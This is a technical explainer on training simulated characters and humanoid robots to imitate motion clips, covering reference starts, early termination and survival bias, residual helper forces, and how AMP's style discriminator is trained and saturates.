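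Returns can understate how much reference starts matter. Without them, the kick policy's return was slightly higher and the backflip policy's was only 8% lower, even though the backflip policy never learned to flip. It made a small hop backwards and stayed upright the whole time, which earned a return of 0.730. The hop probably scores so well because the character in the clip also spends time standing, crouching and recovering from the landing, and a hopping character can match those parts closely.

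The hop scored 0.730 and the real backflip 0.791, a difference that would be easy to overlook. In DeepMimic's main results, a policy trained with both techniques did a real flip but scored 0.729, in a test that used random starting points and ended episodes at a fall. Peng and colleagues trained the backflip three times and saw consistent behaviour, but most of the figures come from a single training run, so the kick policy's small gain means little. The best evidence for reference starts is that the policy trained without them didn't learn to flip, which is obvious on video but barely changes the return.

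Like the miming, the hop is a local optimum, because a proper backflip gets a higher reward under the same formula. Reweighting the reward terms might not have helped, since the policy first needed a way to find the better motion.

### When staying upright pays more than trying

Termination stops a policy from earning reward while on the ground, but it can also discourage difficult movements. If the reward at every step is at least zero and a fall ends all further reward, staying upright never lowers the return, however poor the motion is. This effect is commonly called survival bias.

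AMP's style reward lies between 0 and 1, so continuing an episode never lowers the total reward. When Peng and colleagues used this reward to train a character to imitate a single front flip, the character learned to shuffle forwards and avoid falling.

Suppose a shuffle earns a style reward of 0.3 per step for a full 600-step episode, a total of 180. An attempted flip earns 0.7 per step but ends in a fall after 30 steps, for a total of 21. A policy that has mastered the flip earns 0.7 per step for all 600 steps, a total of 420.

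| Behaviour | Return at discount 0.95 | Return at discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 6.0 | 29.9 |
| Failed flip | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| Mastered flip | 14.0 | 69.8 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards more than a second or two away add little to the return, so a failed flip still has a higher return than the shuffle. Above about 0.98, the shuffle has the higher return because its modest reward adds up over several seconds. At 0.99, the policy would need to succeed in about 23% of its flip attempts for attempting the flip to have a higher average return than shuffling.

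However, AMP used a discount factor of 0.95 for imitating single clips because Peng and colleagues found that this gave closer imitation. They used 0.99 only when there was also a task reward. With the rewards in the example, AMP's character should have preferred a failed flip to a shuffle, so a long horizon doesn't explain the result.

The example overstates the return from early flip attempts, though. It assumes that a failed attempt earns 0.7 per step and lasts a whole second, but attempts early in training will be worse. At a discount factor of 0.95, an attempt that earns 0.7 per step must last at least 11 steps, or 0.37 seconds, to return more than the shuffle, and one that lasts 30 steps must earn more than 0.38 per step. If early attempts fall short of this, training makes flips rarer before the policy gets good at them. This fits Peng and colleagues' description of the shuffle as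 locally optimal.

The front flip was also unusually hard for other reasons. Tracking's average error on it was 0.278 m, its largest on any of the 20 motions, and AMP's was 0.425 m. The front flip was the humanoid's lowest-scoring skill in DeepMimic, at 0.485 of the maximum return. AMP did learn a backflip, though, with an error of 0.150 m. Survival bias probably contributed to the shuffle, but no experiment separated its effect from the difficulty of the clip.

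### What an ended episode is worth

Survival bias depends on the sign of the reward, which designers may choose without considering falls. Generative adversarial imitation learning uses the same reward as ADD, −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. This reward is always positive, so every extra step raises the return. Using log D would also reward resemblance, since it increases with D, but it is always negative, so a policy can gain by falling immediately, as it can with an unbounded squared penalty.

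Subtracting a constant from the reward shifts the bias from prolonging episodes towards ending them early. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 0.16 per step makes the returns of the shuffle and the failed flip about equal. Subtracting 0.5 gives the shuffle a return of −20 and the failed flip a return of 5. But a constant that suits a skilled policy can harm training early on, when a policy may receive less than 0.5 per step whatever it does and would do best to end the episode at once. Sleiman and colleagues make the opposite adjustment in ZEST by adding a constant survival reward, as *KinTwin* does.

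Another fix is to treat the end of an episode as an extra state that the body never leaves, instead of giving it a default value of zero. The discriminator learns a score for this state too. If the reward there is c per step, reaching the state is worth c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The value of an ending then depends on whether the demonstrations also end that way, rather than on whether the reward formula happens to be positive or negative.

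This repair would probably not have produced a front flip. The clip contains no fall, so a well-trained discriminator would score the fallen state as unlike the recording, and AMP's reward for that state would stay close to zero. The incentive to flip would increase only if the shuffle earned less reward or the early attempts at the flip earned more.

Training also has to treat running out of time differently from falling. When a ZEST policy reaches the end of a clip, the simulator adds a short pause and then records a timeout rather than a failure. The training algorithm can then estimate the reward that would have followed. If it assumed zero instead, it would treat finishing the clip as being as bad as a fall.

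### Ending an episode for straying from the clip

Ending an episode when the character falls does not prevent hopping or shuffling, because the character stays on its feet. A stricter rule ends the episode when the body is too far from the reference pose for that moment. Under this rule, a hopping character's episode would end as soon as the character in the clip turned upside down.

Ending an episode when the character strays too far from the matching frame of the clip suits motion tracking. Peng and colleagues say that this rule does not carry over directly to AMP, because AMP does not match each moment to a frame. Measuring the distance to the most similar frame instead would probably not have stopped the shuffle, because a shuffling character always looks somewhat like the upright frames of the clip.

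The limit on distance must be set carefully because a simulated body sometimes has to depart from the recording to keep its balance. *Perpetual Humanoid Control for Real-time Simulated Avatars* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2023) ends an episode when the joints are on average more than 0.5 m from their recorded positions, but leaves the ankles and toes out of this average. A human foot bends in several places and the simulated foot doesn't, so copying the recorded foot exactly can make the character lose its balance. The reward still covers the ankles and toes, which discourages the policy from moving them unnaturally.

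They tested this change on 160 sequences of poses estimated from video, counting a sequence as a failure when the average distance exceeded 0.5 m, which is a loose limit. The success rate rose from 51.2% to 59.4%, or about 13 more sequences, while the average position error rose from 56 to 60 mm. The exemption seems to have improved balance but slightly reduced accuracy.

A large error in one limb barely changes the average over the whole body. The simulated body has 24 links, and 20 remain after the exemption. If the only errors are 1 m at one hand and 0.6 m at the elbow, the average is 0.08 m. The rule catches falls and large drift, but a policy can still track one arm badly without ending the episode. Preventing this requires limits for individual body parts, which *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* sets for selected ones.

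Spacetime bounds, a 2021 method, makes limits around the reference motion central to training. *DiffMimic* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares how many samples DiffMimic and DeepMimic needed before a policy could run for 20 seconds without falling.

| Motion | DeepMimic, million samples | Spacetime bounds, million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 23.8 | 4.1 |
| Run | 19.3 | 4.1 |
| Dance | 24.6 | 10.0 |
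| Cartwheel | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Backflip | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Jump | 25.7 | 41.6 |

With the bounds, walking and running took much less training, but the backflip and the jump took more. A tight limit may prevent useless exploration when a policy is learning a simple gait, but it may also cut off many imperfect jumps that the policy could have learned from. The two systems may differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the bounds.

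### Strict at first, looser later

In *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019) end an episode as soon as the reward for a single step falls below a threshold, which they lower steadily from 0.75 to 0.5 during training. Their reward is like DeepMimic's and has a maximum of 1.

The rule is strictest when the policy is at its worst. With reference starts, every episode begins on the clip with a high reward, but an untrained policy soon strays. The strict threshold then ends the episode before it wastes more samples, so training concentrates on the states closest to the reference. As the policy improves, the lower threshold lets it practise returning from larger errors.

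Babadi and colleagues trained walking controllers for a wolf, an orc and a two-legged machine in under four hours each on a four-core computer. They had no motion recordings for these characters, so they first used a search algorithm to produce a walking cycle for each to imitate. The short training time reflects the whole method, including starting episodes from points in the reference cycle.

A threshold on the reward misses errors that the reward barely penalizes. If DeepMimic's tracking reward alone determined termination, a policy that ignored only the hands and feet would stay above even the strictest threshold. At the final threshold of 0.5, it could also ignore the velocities and the centre of mass, since a perfect pose alone earns 0.65. A limit measured in metres doesn't depend on the reward's weights, so it can catch these errors.

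### Moving the body back to the clip

Ren and colleagues found that reference starts, with or without early termination, failed to produce a working backflip in DiffMimic. DiffMimic's simulator can calculate how a small change in each action alters the later tracking errors, and training adjusts the policy directly to reduce their sum, instead of using PPO.

This is probably because termination affects the two kinds of training differently. PPO compares the returns of different attempts, and a policy that falls gets a lower return because it misses the remaining reward. DiffMimic calculates how changes to the policy would change the errors that occurred. An episode that ends early has no later errors to include, so its total error may even be smaller. The policy then has no penalty for falling to learn from.

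DiffMimic instead resets the body to the reference pose whenever the error passes a threshold, and the episode continues from there. The character learned to flip with these resets, but without them it bent down and supported itself on its arms instead of jumping. Resetting at random times also produced a flip, but with some very awkward frames. On the worst 1% of frames, the pose error was 0.357 with no resets, 0.195 with the best random setting and 0.110 with the best threshold.

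Reference starts did help once these resets were in place. The backflip needed 3.8 million samples instead of 14.9 million, and the average pose error fell from 0.105 to 0.058 m. The failure shows that a technique developed for PPO may need to be combined with a different one under another training method, not that reference starts are ineffective in general.

### Starting on the ground

Termination and resets both prevent the policy from practising what to do after a serious mistake. If every training episode ends at a fall, a character that falls after training has no experience of recovering. Older avatar systems often put a fallen character back into the reference pose. Luo and colleagues observe that this can fail repeatedly when the poses come from noisy video, because the character restarts in a bad pose and falls again.

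Their controller learns to recover by training on episodes that begin in failure. The simulator drops the humanoid on the ground, places it 2 to 5 m from the reference, or does both. Starting this way could easily bring back the problem of miming on the ground, so they also change the goal. During recovery, the policy receives only the target's position and orientation, without the pose of its limbs. It gets a reward for moving closer to the target and for moving like the people in a set of mostly walking and running clips, and a penalty for using energy.

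In 95.0% of 1,000 trials with a motionless reference, the humanoid got up from the ground and reached the reference within five seconds, and in 98.8% it did so within ten. Learning to recover did not reduce imitation success on the video sequences, which went from 86.9% to 88.7%. An episode can therefore include time on the ground without teaching the policy to stay there, as long as the policy gets no reward for copying the clip while lying down.

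### Practising the hard segments

Choosing starting points evenly works well for a two-second clip but wastes training on long ones. ZEST's table-tennis motion lasts 30 seconds. If one second of it is difficult, only about 3% of episodes begin there, while the policy keeps training on segments it can already track.

Sleiman and colleagues divide all their clips into short segments of equal length and give each one a failure level, which is an average of recent tracking results that gives newer results more weight. The probability of starting an episode in a segment is roughly proportional to exp(a × failure level), where a larger constant a favours difficult segments more strongly. With a = 3, for example, a segment with a failure level of 0.9 would get about 11 times as many starts as one with a level of 0.1. Every segment keeps a small minimum probability so that the policy doesn't forget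 the easy ones.

Sleiman and colleagues tested adaptive starts by training one policy on 15 motions for Atlas, from a squat to a cartwheel followed by a backflip. They ran each motion 10,000 times in simulation, with random pushes, sensor noise and changes in friction and mass. Without adaptive starts, success rates were lower, especially on the hardest motions. Several reduced variants of the method came closer to the full method's average success rate between 10 and 20 hours of training, but the full method kept a higher success rate on its worst motions. Sleiman and colleagues also call adaptive starts crucial for learning the table-tennis motion on the smaller Unitree G1.

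The benefit shows mainly in the worst cases, because a policy can have a good average while failing one segment every time. In MimicX, extra practice near failures improved results, which also supports this approach.

Luo and colleagues run the policy on the full collection, pick out the whole clips that it fails, and train on those. Because the policy forgot older clips while learning new ones, they freeze the trained network, add a new one for the remaining failures, and finally train another network to combine them. On the video sequences, combining several networks gave 66.2% success without this progressive training and 86.9% with it. The finished controller completed 98.9% of 11,313 training clips, but high jumps and backflips remained difficult.

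Both methods can keep choosing starts in a segment that the body cannot perform, because its failure level stays high however much the policy practises. This leaves fewer starts for segments that the policy could still improve. A failure measure that leaves out a body part will also miss segments in which the policy tracks that part poorly. Sleiman and colleagues found that episodes with very fast rotation, such as handstands, cartwheels and backflips, often ended almost immediately even with reference starts, so they also support the body with a temporary helper force.

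## Helper forces and reference motions the body cannot perform

A motion that is easy for a person may be impossible for a simulated body or a robot with different masses, feet or motors. No policy can then track the reference exactly. A designer can change the reference until the body can follow it, or add an outside force that moves the body along the reference. This force can greatly raise the tracking reward, but the policy may learn to rely on it instead of balancing.

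### Why a reference can be impossible

Yuan and Kitani (2020), in *Residual Force Control for Agile Human Behavior Imitation and Extended Motion Synthesis*, start from the standard equation of motion for a simulated body:

B(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = (0, τ) + contact forces

The list q holds the position and orientation of the pelvis, followed by every joint angle. B is the body's inertia, C covers effects that depend on velocity, g is gravity and τ is the torque at each joint. The 0 stands for six zeros, three for moving the pelvis and three for turning it, because no motor acts on the pelvis from outside.

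A body can change the path of its centre of mass only by pushing on something, usually the ground. In the air, its centre of mass follows a parabola however its joints move.

Even a good recording can become physically impossible to perform when a designer resizes it. Suppose a designer shrinks a recorded jump to 80% of its size to fit a smaller robot but keeps the timing. The robot then has to fall 80% as far in the same time, as if gravity were 7.85 m/s² instead of 9.81. No joint torque can achieve that. Zhang and colleagues therefore shorten the clip as well, multiplying its duration by √0.8, or about 0.89. They report that policies track the motion less well without this correction, especially in sprinting and other motions with frequent flight phases.

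Other mismatches between the body and the reference motion are harder to correct. Yuan and Kitani's humanoid has 20 rigid parts, while a person has hundreds of bones and muscles. They built it from one person's skeleton but trained it on clips of several people. Real robots also have limits on torque and speed, which Sleiman and colleagues say computer graphics work often ignores.

Bora's hand-made leg lift was impossible for a simpler reason. The motion put the centre of mass 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot, so gravity exerts a torque of about 143 newton-metres about the foot on the 69.35 kg humanoid, which has no support on the other side to counter it.

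Bora explains that when the body cannot perform the reference motion, a policy still loses a lot of reward by falling. The best policy therefore stays upright and gets as close to the reference as it can, as measured by the reward. Its contacts with the ground can differ from those in the reference. Bora's policy kept both feet on the ground, which never caused a fall and still let it match much of the pose.

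This also explains why Bora's seven changes to the training all failed. Changing the reward affects which possible motion counts as closest to the reference, and changing the starts or the exploration affects which motions the policy tries, but none of these changes makes the body able to stand on one leg.

### Repairing the reference

Bora's remedy is to check the reference motion before designing any reward. For each pose where the robot stands on one foot, the designer draws a vertical line down from the centre of mass and checks that it lands on the sole. The leg lift fails this test by a wide margin.

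The repair leans the body over the supporting foot. Bora rolled the supporting leg sideways and turned the ankle by the same angle in the opposite direction to keep the sole flat. Each degree moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 m, so closing the gap would take 22°. Bora used 20°, which is within the joint's limit of 27° and left an offset of 0.02 m.

The next check is to play the repaired motion through the joint controllers without a policy. Bora accepts the reference if the robot makes the intended contacts for at least part of the motion. The repaired leg lift exceeded this standard, with the foot staying off the ground throughout.

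Even so, a policy that had to discover the sideways lean from the reward failed to find it, holding the joint between −1° and −3° when the target was −20°. The reference was no longer the obstacle, so this looks like a local optimum. A small lean doesn't let the robot lift its foot, and a large one probably makes it fall unless the rest of the motion is already right.

Bora's answer is to add the reference angles to the policy's output, as Sleiman and colleagues do in ZEST, so that training starts from the lift and only has to correct it. The measurements cover only the played-back motion, so they show that the starting point is good but not how much a policy trained this way would improve on it.

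Checking that the centre of mass stays over the supporting foot works only for slow movements. A runner's centre of mass is often outside the supporting foot, and a runner in flight has no supporting foot. Having the robot play back the reference without feedback is a more general test, but failing it is weak evidence that a fast motion is impossible, because small errors grow when nothing corrects them. A backflip that a trained policy could perform may well fail this test.

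Not every impossible reference needs repair. Sleiman and colleagues trained policies on animations that were partly beyond the robots' abilities, and the policies departed from the animations where necessary. In an inverted handstand on the real Atlas, the average joint error was 0.074 radians (4°), but the largest was 0.95 radians (54°). A brief departure like this does little harm if the rest of the motion keeps its character, but in the leg lift the policy dropped the part that was the purpose of the motion.

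### Adding a force to the pelvis

Yuan and Kitani change the body's physics instead of the reference motion. Their method, residual force control, lets the policy apply external forces to the body as well as choose joint targets. They developed two versions.

In the explicit version, the designer must choose which body parts can receive an added force. For each of these parts, the policy outputs nine numbers that specify a force, a torque and the point where they act. The simulator then computes how these affect the pelvis and every joint.

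The implicit version skips this decision and gives the policy only the total effect on the pelvis, a list of six numbers called η. The equation becomes

B(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = (η, τ) + contact forces

Yuan and Kitani leave out the helper forces' effect on the other joints because the motors can already produce torques there. The six force and torque components at the root are no longer fixed at zero, so the body can change its overall motion without pushing on anything. It can hover, turn in mid-air or stand in a pose that would otherwise make it topple.

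An alternative to a helper force is to correct the body's pose directly after each simulation step, but this could push a foot through the floor or break other contacts. A force leaves the contact calculation intact, so the character can't sink into the floor, though it can float above it.

### How little the force costs

The policy should use the force only when it has to, so Yuan and Kitani add a bonus for keeping it small:

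reward = imitation reward + 0.1 × exp(−k × squared size of η)

The imitation reward has a maximum of 1 and the bonus a maximum of 0.1, so the total can reach 1.1. The bonus is an exponential kernel and, like the tracking terms, flattens out when its argument is large. It never falls below zero, so the policy loses at most 0.1 of reward per step for using even an unlimited force.

The table shows how much different forces reduce the bonus. The force in newtons is the network's output times 100, and k is 1. The calculation assumes that the bonus uses the output before this scaling. If the bonus used the force in newtons instead, 3 N would eliminate almost all of it, and larger forces would reduce it by about the same amount.

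| Force on the pelvis | Bonus received | Reward lost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 N | 0.078 | 0.022 |
| 100 N | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| 200 N | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| 300 N | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 N | 0.000 | 0.100 |

A policy that already uses 300 N of helper force gets no extra reward for using less, unless it makes a large reduction all at once. Increasing the force to 1,000 N, which is enough to carry an adult, doesn't lower its reward either.

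A policy can easily gain more reward by avoiding falls than it loses by using the helper force. For example, suppose two policies both track perfectly while upright, with Yuan and Kitani's discount factor of 0.95. One uses no force, receives a reward of 1.1 per step and sometimes falls. The other uses unlimited force, receives 1.0 per step and never falls. The second policy has the higher expected return if the first has more than about a 0.5% chance of falling at each step. At 30 steps per second, that is about one fall every six seconds, and a policy learning acrobatics falls far more often at first.

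An episode ends when the pelvis drops 0.1 m below its lowest height in the clip. An upward force on the pelvis prevents this drop, so the rule adds to the policy's incentive to use the force.

The method would also have hidden the fault in Bora's leg lift. A torque of 143 newton-metres on the pelvis would hold the robot in its impossible pose, at a penalty of 0.087 per step. The tracking reward would be high, so the designer would have no reason to check the reference.

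### What residual forces achieved

Yuan and Kitani compared two versions of their method, residual force control, with DeepMimic on eight difficult clips: three of ballet, a backflip, a cartwheel, a jump kick, a side flip and a handspring. They trained three policies for each method on each clip, with 100 million steps per policy. Both methods used the same imitation reward, with settings tuned to suit DeepMimic. Both versions of residual force control learned faster than DeepMimic on every clip and ended with higher returns. DeepMimic failed to reproduce the ballet.

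The returns leave out the bonus for keeping the helper force small, so they measure how well a policy imitates the motion but not how much the force helps it. A policy with the force can do everything that a policy without it can, and more, so it should score higher.

Yuan and Kitani believe that DeepMimic failed on the ballet because the humanoid could not generate the forces the motion needed. They may be right, but the helper force also makes balancing easier in motions the body could perform unaided. DeepMimic had already learned a backflip, a cartwheel and a sideflip from other clips, so for those skills the helper force probably made learning easier rather than possible. Plotting the force over each clip would help distinguish the two explanations. If the body was incapable only at certain moments, the force should be close to zero during the rest of the motion.

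A second experiment suggests a smaller benefit. A network predicted the next two seconds of a person's movement, and a policy with residual forces followed the prediction. The table compares this system with versions that each lack one component.

| Version | Average pose error | Pose error after two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.498 | 2.893 |
| No residual forces | 2.610 | 3.150 |
| Reference angles not added to the policy's output | 3.099 | 3.634 |

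Removing the forces raised the average error by 4%, while no longer adding the reference angles raised it by 24%. Real robots can also add the reference angles, and this is the method that Bora and Sleiman and colleagues use. The errors are measured against what the person actually did next, so they include prediction mistakes, which may hide some of the forces' effect on tracking.

The same system imitated recordings of people sitting down, even though the simulation contained no chair, because the residual force held the character up where the seat should have been. Yuan and Kitani present this as an advantage, and it is one for an animator who will draw the chair later. But it also shows that the force can replace any support the body lacks, and the reward is the same whether that support is a chair missing from the simulation or a leg the policy isn't using.

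Yuan and Kitani intend the method for animation and for estimating poses from video, where the result only has to look right. They don't propose it for robots in this form, since a real robot can't push on itself from outside. But they suggest that the forces could speed up early training for real robots, and that the size of the force a motion needs could guide the design of better bodies.

### Imitation without the force

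Luo and colleagues object to residual forces even for animation. They call the residual force a "hand of God" that moves the humanoid like a puppet, and say it leads to flying, floating and swinging, particularly in difficult sequences. Their controller, PHC, uses no residual force. It imitated 98.9% of the training clips from AMASS, a large collection of motion capture, while an earlier controller called UHC imitated 97% with the force.

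Those two figures come from systems that differ in many ways. Luo and colleagues also compared UHC with and without the force, which is a fairer test of its effect. The table gives the share of motions completed with the joints staying within 0.5 m of the reference on average. The last column gives the acceleration error, which rises when the body shakes.

| Controller | AMASS training clips | AMASS test clips | Human3.6M clips | Acceleration error, AMASS test (mm/frame²) |
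|---|---|---|---|---|
| UHC with the force | 97.0% | 96.4% | 87.0% | 9.7 |
| UHC without the force | 84.5% | 62.6% | 23.6% | 22.8 |
| PHC, no force | 98.9% | 96.4% | 92.9% | 6.8 |

Without the force, UHC's completion rate was 12.5 percentage points lower on its training clips and 63.4 points lower on clips from Human3.6M, a dataset it had not trained on. The force evidently helped most on unfamiliar motions.

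PHC's results show that for most of these motions, the force was making up for a weakness in the policy rather than for a body that couldn't perform them. PHC completed 92.9% of the Human3.6M clips with no outside force, so the body can stay within the limit on at least that many. The limit is loose, but PHC was also about as accurate as UHC was with the force. Its average position error was 37.5 mm on the AMASS training clips, compared with 36.4 mm for UHC, and 50.3 mm on Human3.6M, compared with 59.7 mm.

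Luo and colleagues had removed clips in which people use objects such as chairs, so the comparison leaves out the cases where an outside force is most justified. PHC also struggles with high jumps and backflips, but Luo and colleagues could train a separate controller for each of those clips, which again suggests that the motions are hard to learn rather than impossible to perform.

Without the helper force, UHC kept its balance by shaking rapidly, and its acceleration error on the test clips more than doubled. PHC discourages this shaking with an energy penalty, which subtracts 0.0005 times the sum of (torque × joint speed)² over all joints. Half of PHC's main reward comes from an AMP discriminator, which also favours smoother motion.

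It is hard to say which of PHC's changes replaced the force. On motions estimated from video, UHC completed 58.1% with the force and 18.1% without it. Even PHC's single-network versions came close to UHC with the force, completing 51.2% with strict termination and 59.4% with relaxed termination. Both versions had the style reward and the energy penalty, which may account for much of the gain, but PHC and UHC also differ in other ways.

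### Withdrawing the help during training

A helper force can still be useful early in training, when a policy falls too soon to learn much, as long as the force is gone by the end. Yuan and Kitani suggested this warm-up. Later systems differ in what sets the force and what makes it shrink.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots*, train a second network alongside the policy to apply a force and a torque to the pelvis of a simulated Unitree G1, which weighs 35 kg (about 343 N). Their method, A2CF, keeps each component within a bound that shrinks during training. For walking, the initial bound is 40 N in each horizontal direction and 10 N vertically, so the force can steady the robot but can't carry its weight. For a backflip, the vertical bound rises to 100 N during the jump and flight.

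The bound shrinks by 20% whenever the network uses less than half of it, and by another 20% at each update once the robot has learned the skill. As written, the rule would also enlarge the bound if the force exceeded it by half, but the force always stays within the bound, so the bound can only shrink.

Cao and colleagues use two measures to keep the policy from depending on the helper force. The first switches off each component of the force at random with a probability of 20%. If the six components drop out independently, all six are off only about once in 16,000 times, so the policy mostly trains with partial help and rarely with none.

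The other measure is a bonus for using little force, which begins when the policy has reached 80% of its target:

bonus = 2 × exp(−2 × force / bound)

Like Yuan and Kitani's bonus, this one can't fall below zero, so using force can reduce the policy's reward by at most 2 per step. But it uses the size of the force rather than its square, so even a small force noticeably lowers the bonus. It also divides that size by the current bound, so the same force lowers the bonus more as the bound shrinks. Most importantly, the bound limits the force even when the bonus is too weak to limit it.

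The walking policy reached the hardest terrain after about 4,000 training iterations with the helper force and about 10,000 without it. The force had fallen below 0.1 N by about 7,000 iterations. The backflip policy eventually succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, and a dancing policy tracked its clips more accurately than the unassisted one. Cao and colleagues used the same random seed for all methods, so the results don't show how much the learning times vary from run to run.

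### Help that follows a formula

In ZEST, no network chooses the helper force. Sleiman and colleagues calculate the force and torque that would make the torso follow the reference, including an upward force that cancels gravity. They then apply only a fraction of it:

fraction = 1 − similarity / 0.8, kept between 0 and 0.6

The similarity is an average of recent tracking scores for the segment of the clip where the episode starts. If an episode ends early, the missing steps count as zero. The robot gets half of the calculated force at a similarity of 0.4, a quarter at 0.6, and none at 0.8 or above. Because of the cap of 0.6, a robot standing still must carry at least 40% of its own weight.

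Although the rule gives more help after failure, a policy gains almost nothing by failing in order to keep that help. The fraction stays fixed during an episode, each new result changes the average by only 0.5%, and PPO credits an action with rewards from the same episode. The policy's inputs also don't include how much help it is getting, which makes it harder to learn one way of moving with help and another without.

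The formula may never remove the help if the body cannot perform the reference motion. The help ends only if the similarity reaches 0.8, and the robot has to reach that score while the help is shrinking. Suppose a policy scores 0.5 on a segment without help, and full help would add another 0.5. The fraction of help applied then settles at about 0.23 and the similarity at about 0.62, so the help never ends. A designer could log this fraction for every segment, since a segment that still needs help at the end of training is either very hard to learn or impossible for the body.

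In Sleiman and colleagues' test on 15 motions, the helper force mainly saved training time. A policy trained without it needed about 20 hours to perform roughly as well as the full method did after 10. The difference was largest for motions in which the body turns over, such as a cartwheel followed by a backflip. For simpler motions, the researchers could often reduce or remove the force with little effect.

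Zhang and colleagues use a similar force in HuMBLE, but only to train a teacher policy, which receives the full reference motion. They keep the force below full support so that the teacher does not adapt too closely to the altered physics. A second policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only a speed command and the robot's sensors. It trains further on commands that the recordings barely cover. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of the force, which may be small because HuMBLE trains walking and running, and Sleiman and colleagues saw little benefit for simple motions.

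### Checking that the policy no longer needs help

A helper force that shrinks during training is encouraging, but even a small force can matter if it comes at the right moment. Suppose a 35 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground and 1 cm outside its foot. A sideways push of only 5 N at that height would stop it from tipping over. An average of 5 N would look negligible next to the robot's weight, yet the robot might fall without it. The 0.1 N that Cao and colleagues reached could correct an offset of only 0.2 mm.

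A direct way to measure how much a policy depends on the force is to switch the force off in the simulator, run the same policy again on the same motions with the same random pushes, and see how much performance drops. Luo and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure this, because they trained the version of UHC without the force separately, so it could learn other ways of balancing.

Real robots are the strictest test of whether a policy still depends on the helper force, since the force doesn't exist there. Policies from ZEST performed cartwheels on Atlas and the G1, a handstand on Atlas and continuous backflips on Spot. The force helped most with these kinds of motion in training, so dependence would most likely show in them. The G1 also climbed onto a box in five out of five attempts, and climbed down in five out of five. HuMBLE's policies walk on three real humanoids, and A2CF's walking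 policy worked on grass and cobblestones.

A policy that succeeds on a real robot does not depend on the helper force for the motions tested, but a policy can also fail there for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues' first policy for the G1 stumbled on the real robot because the ankles were too stiff, which had caused no trouble in simulation. Training on uneven ground fixed the problem. A designer who had not tested the policy with the force switched off might have blamed the helper force instead.

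Cao and colleagues lacked the money and space to try the backflip on a real robot. Instead, they ran the policy without the helper force in a second simulator and got similar results. This is good evidence that the policy can flip unaided, but not that the real G1's motors could produce the flip.

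## How the style discriminator is trained and kept stable

AMP's style reward changes throughout training because the discriminator that produces it is still learning. A discriminator that learns too fast may score all of the policy's motion close to zero, while one that learns too slowly can reward motion that looks nothing like the recordings. Researchers have tried many ways to balance the two networks but have measured the effects of only some.

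### One round of training

Peng and colleagues train AMP's policy and discriminator together in rounds:

1. The policy controls the character for 4,096 steps, spread over episodes that start at random moments of the recordings.
2. The discriminator gives each pair of successive states a score, D. Its inputs are the velocity and rotation speed of the pelvis, the angle and velocity of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis.
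3. The program converts each score into a style reward and adds the task reward, if there is one.
4. The new pairs go into a replay buffer, which holds the policy's motion from recent rounds.
5. The discriminator trains on batches of 256 pairs from the recordings and 256 from the buffer.
6. PPO updates the policy and the value network, using only the 4,096 new steps.

A policy needs 100 to 300 million steps, so the program runs this loop between about 24,000 and 73,000 times. The rewards in step 3 come from the discriminator as it was before step 5, so the policy always learns from a discriminator that has not yet trained on the policy's newest motion.

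The discriminator learns by reducing a least-squares loss:

loss = average of (D − 1)² over recorded pairs + average of (D + 1)² over the policy's pairs

This pulls the scores of recorded pairs towards 1 and those of the policy's pairs towards −1. Unlike the D in ADD's reward, this one is not a probability and can be any number. The style reward is

reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

A score of 1 gives the full reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 or lower gives nothing. The reward also falls for scores above 1, to 0.75 at a score of 2 and 0 at a score of 3, so the policy can't gain by raising the score above 1.

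Generative adversarial imitation learning, on which AMP builds, used a cross-entropy loss instead. That loss turns the raw score into a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. A raw score of −12 becomes a probability of 0.000006 and a score of −10 becomes 0.00005, so when a policy improves from −12 to −10, its reward barely changes. The least-squares loss has a fixed target of −1, so it does not keep pushing scores down. Peng and colleagues chose it because it had worked well in image generation.

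### The score an ideal discriminator would give

The loss determines what score each pair of states should get. Let p_data be how often a particular pair occurs in the recordings, and p_policy how often it occurs in the policy's motion. That pair contributes

p_data (D − 1)² + p_policy (D + 1)²

to the loss. The contribution is smallest where its slope with respect to D is zero:

p_data (D − 1) + p_policy (D + 1) = 0

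Solving for D gives the ideal score:

D = (p_data − p_policy) / (p_data + p_policy)

Substituting this into the reward formula gives 1 − (p_policy / (p_data + p_policy))².

| Where the pair occurs | Ideal score | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the recordings | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as often in the recordings | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often in the policy's motion | −0.5 | 0.44 |
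| Only in the policy's motion | −1 | 0 |

A policy that reproduced the recordings perfectly would get a style reward of 0.75 for every pair. This is the highest average that any policy can get from an ideal discriminator, because a policy that produces some pairs too rarely must produce others too often. If the average stays well above 0.75, the discriminator has probably not adapted to the policy's current motion.

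The ideal score depends only on how often a pair occurs, not on how close it is to the recorded pairs. A pair that never occurs in the recordings therefore gets a reward of 0, whether it differs from a recorded pair by one degree or shows the character lying face down.

### When everything scores near zero

Real discriminators come close to this ideal when the dataset is small. The backflip clip contains only about 52 pairs at 30 steps per second. AMP's discriminator has hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, with more than 500,000 weights between them, so it can memorize the 52 pairs and give everything else a score near −1. A nearly correct flip and a fall then both receive a reward of about 0, which gives PPO no signal to favor the flip.

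According to *PDM* (2026), the discriminators of legged robots can saturate early in training because they rely on a few features that easily distinguish recorded motion from the policy's. One such feature is probably the random noise in the policy's actions. In AMP, this noise stays the same size throughout training, so the simulated joints shake slightly while the recorded ones move smoothly. The discriminator could use this shaking to distinguish even an excellent policy from the recordings.

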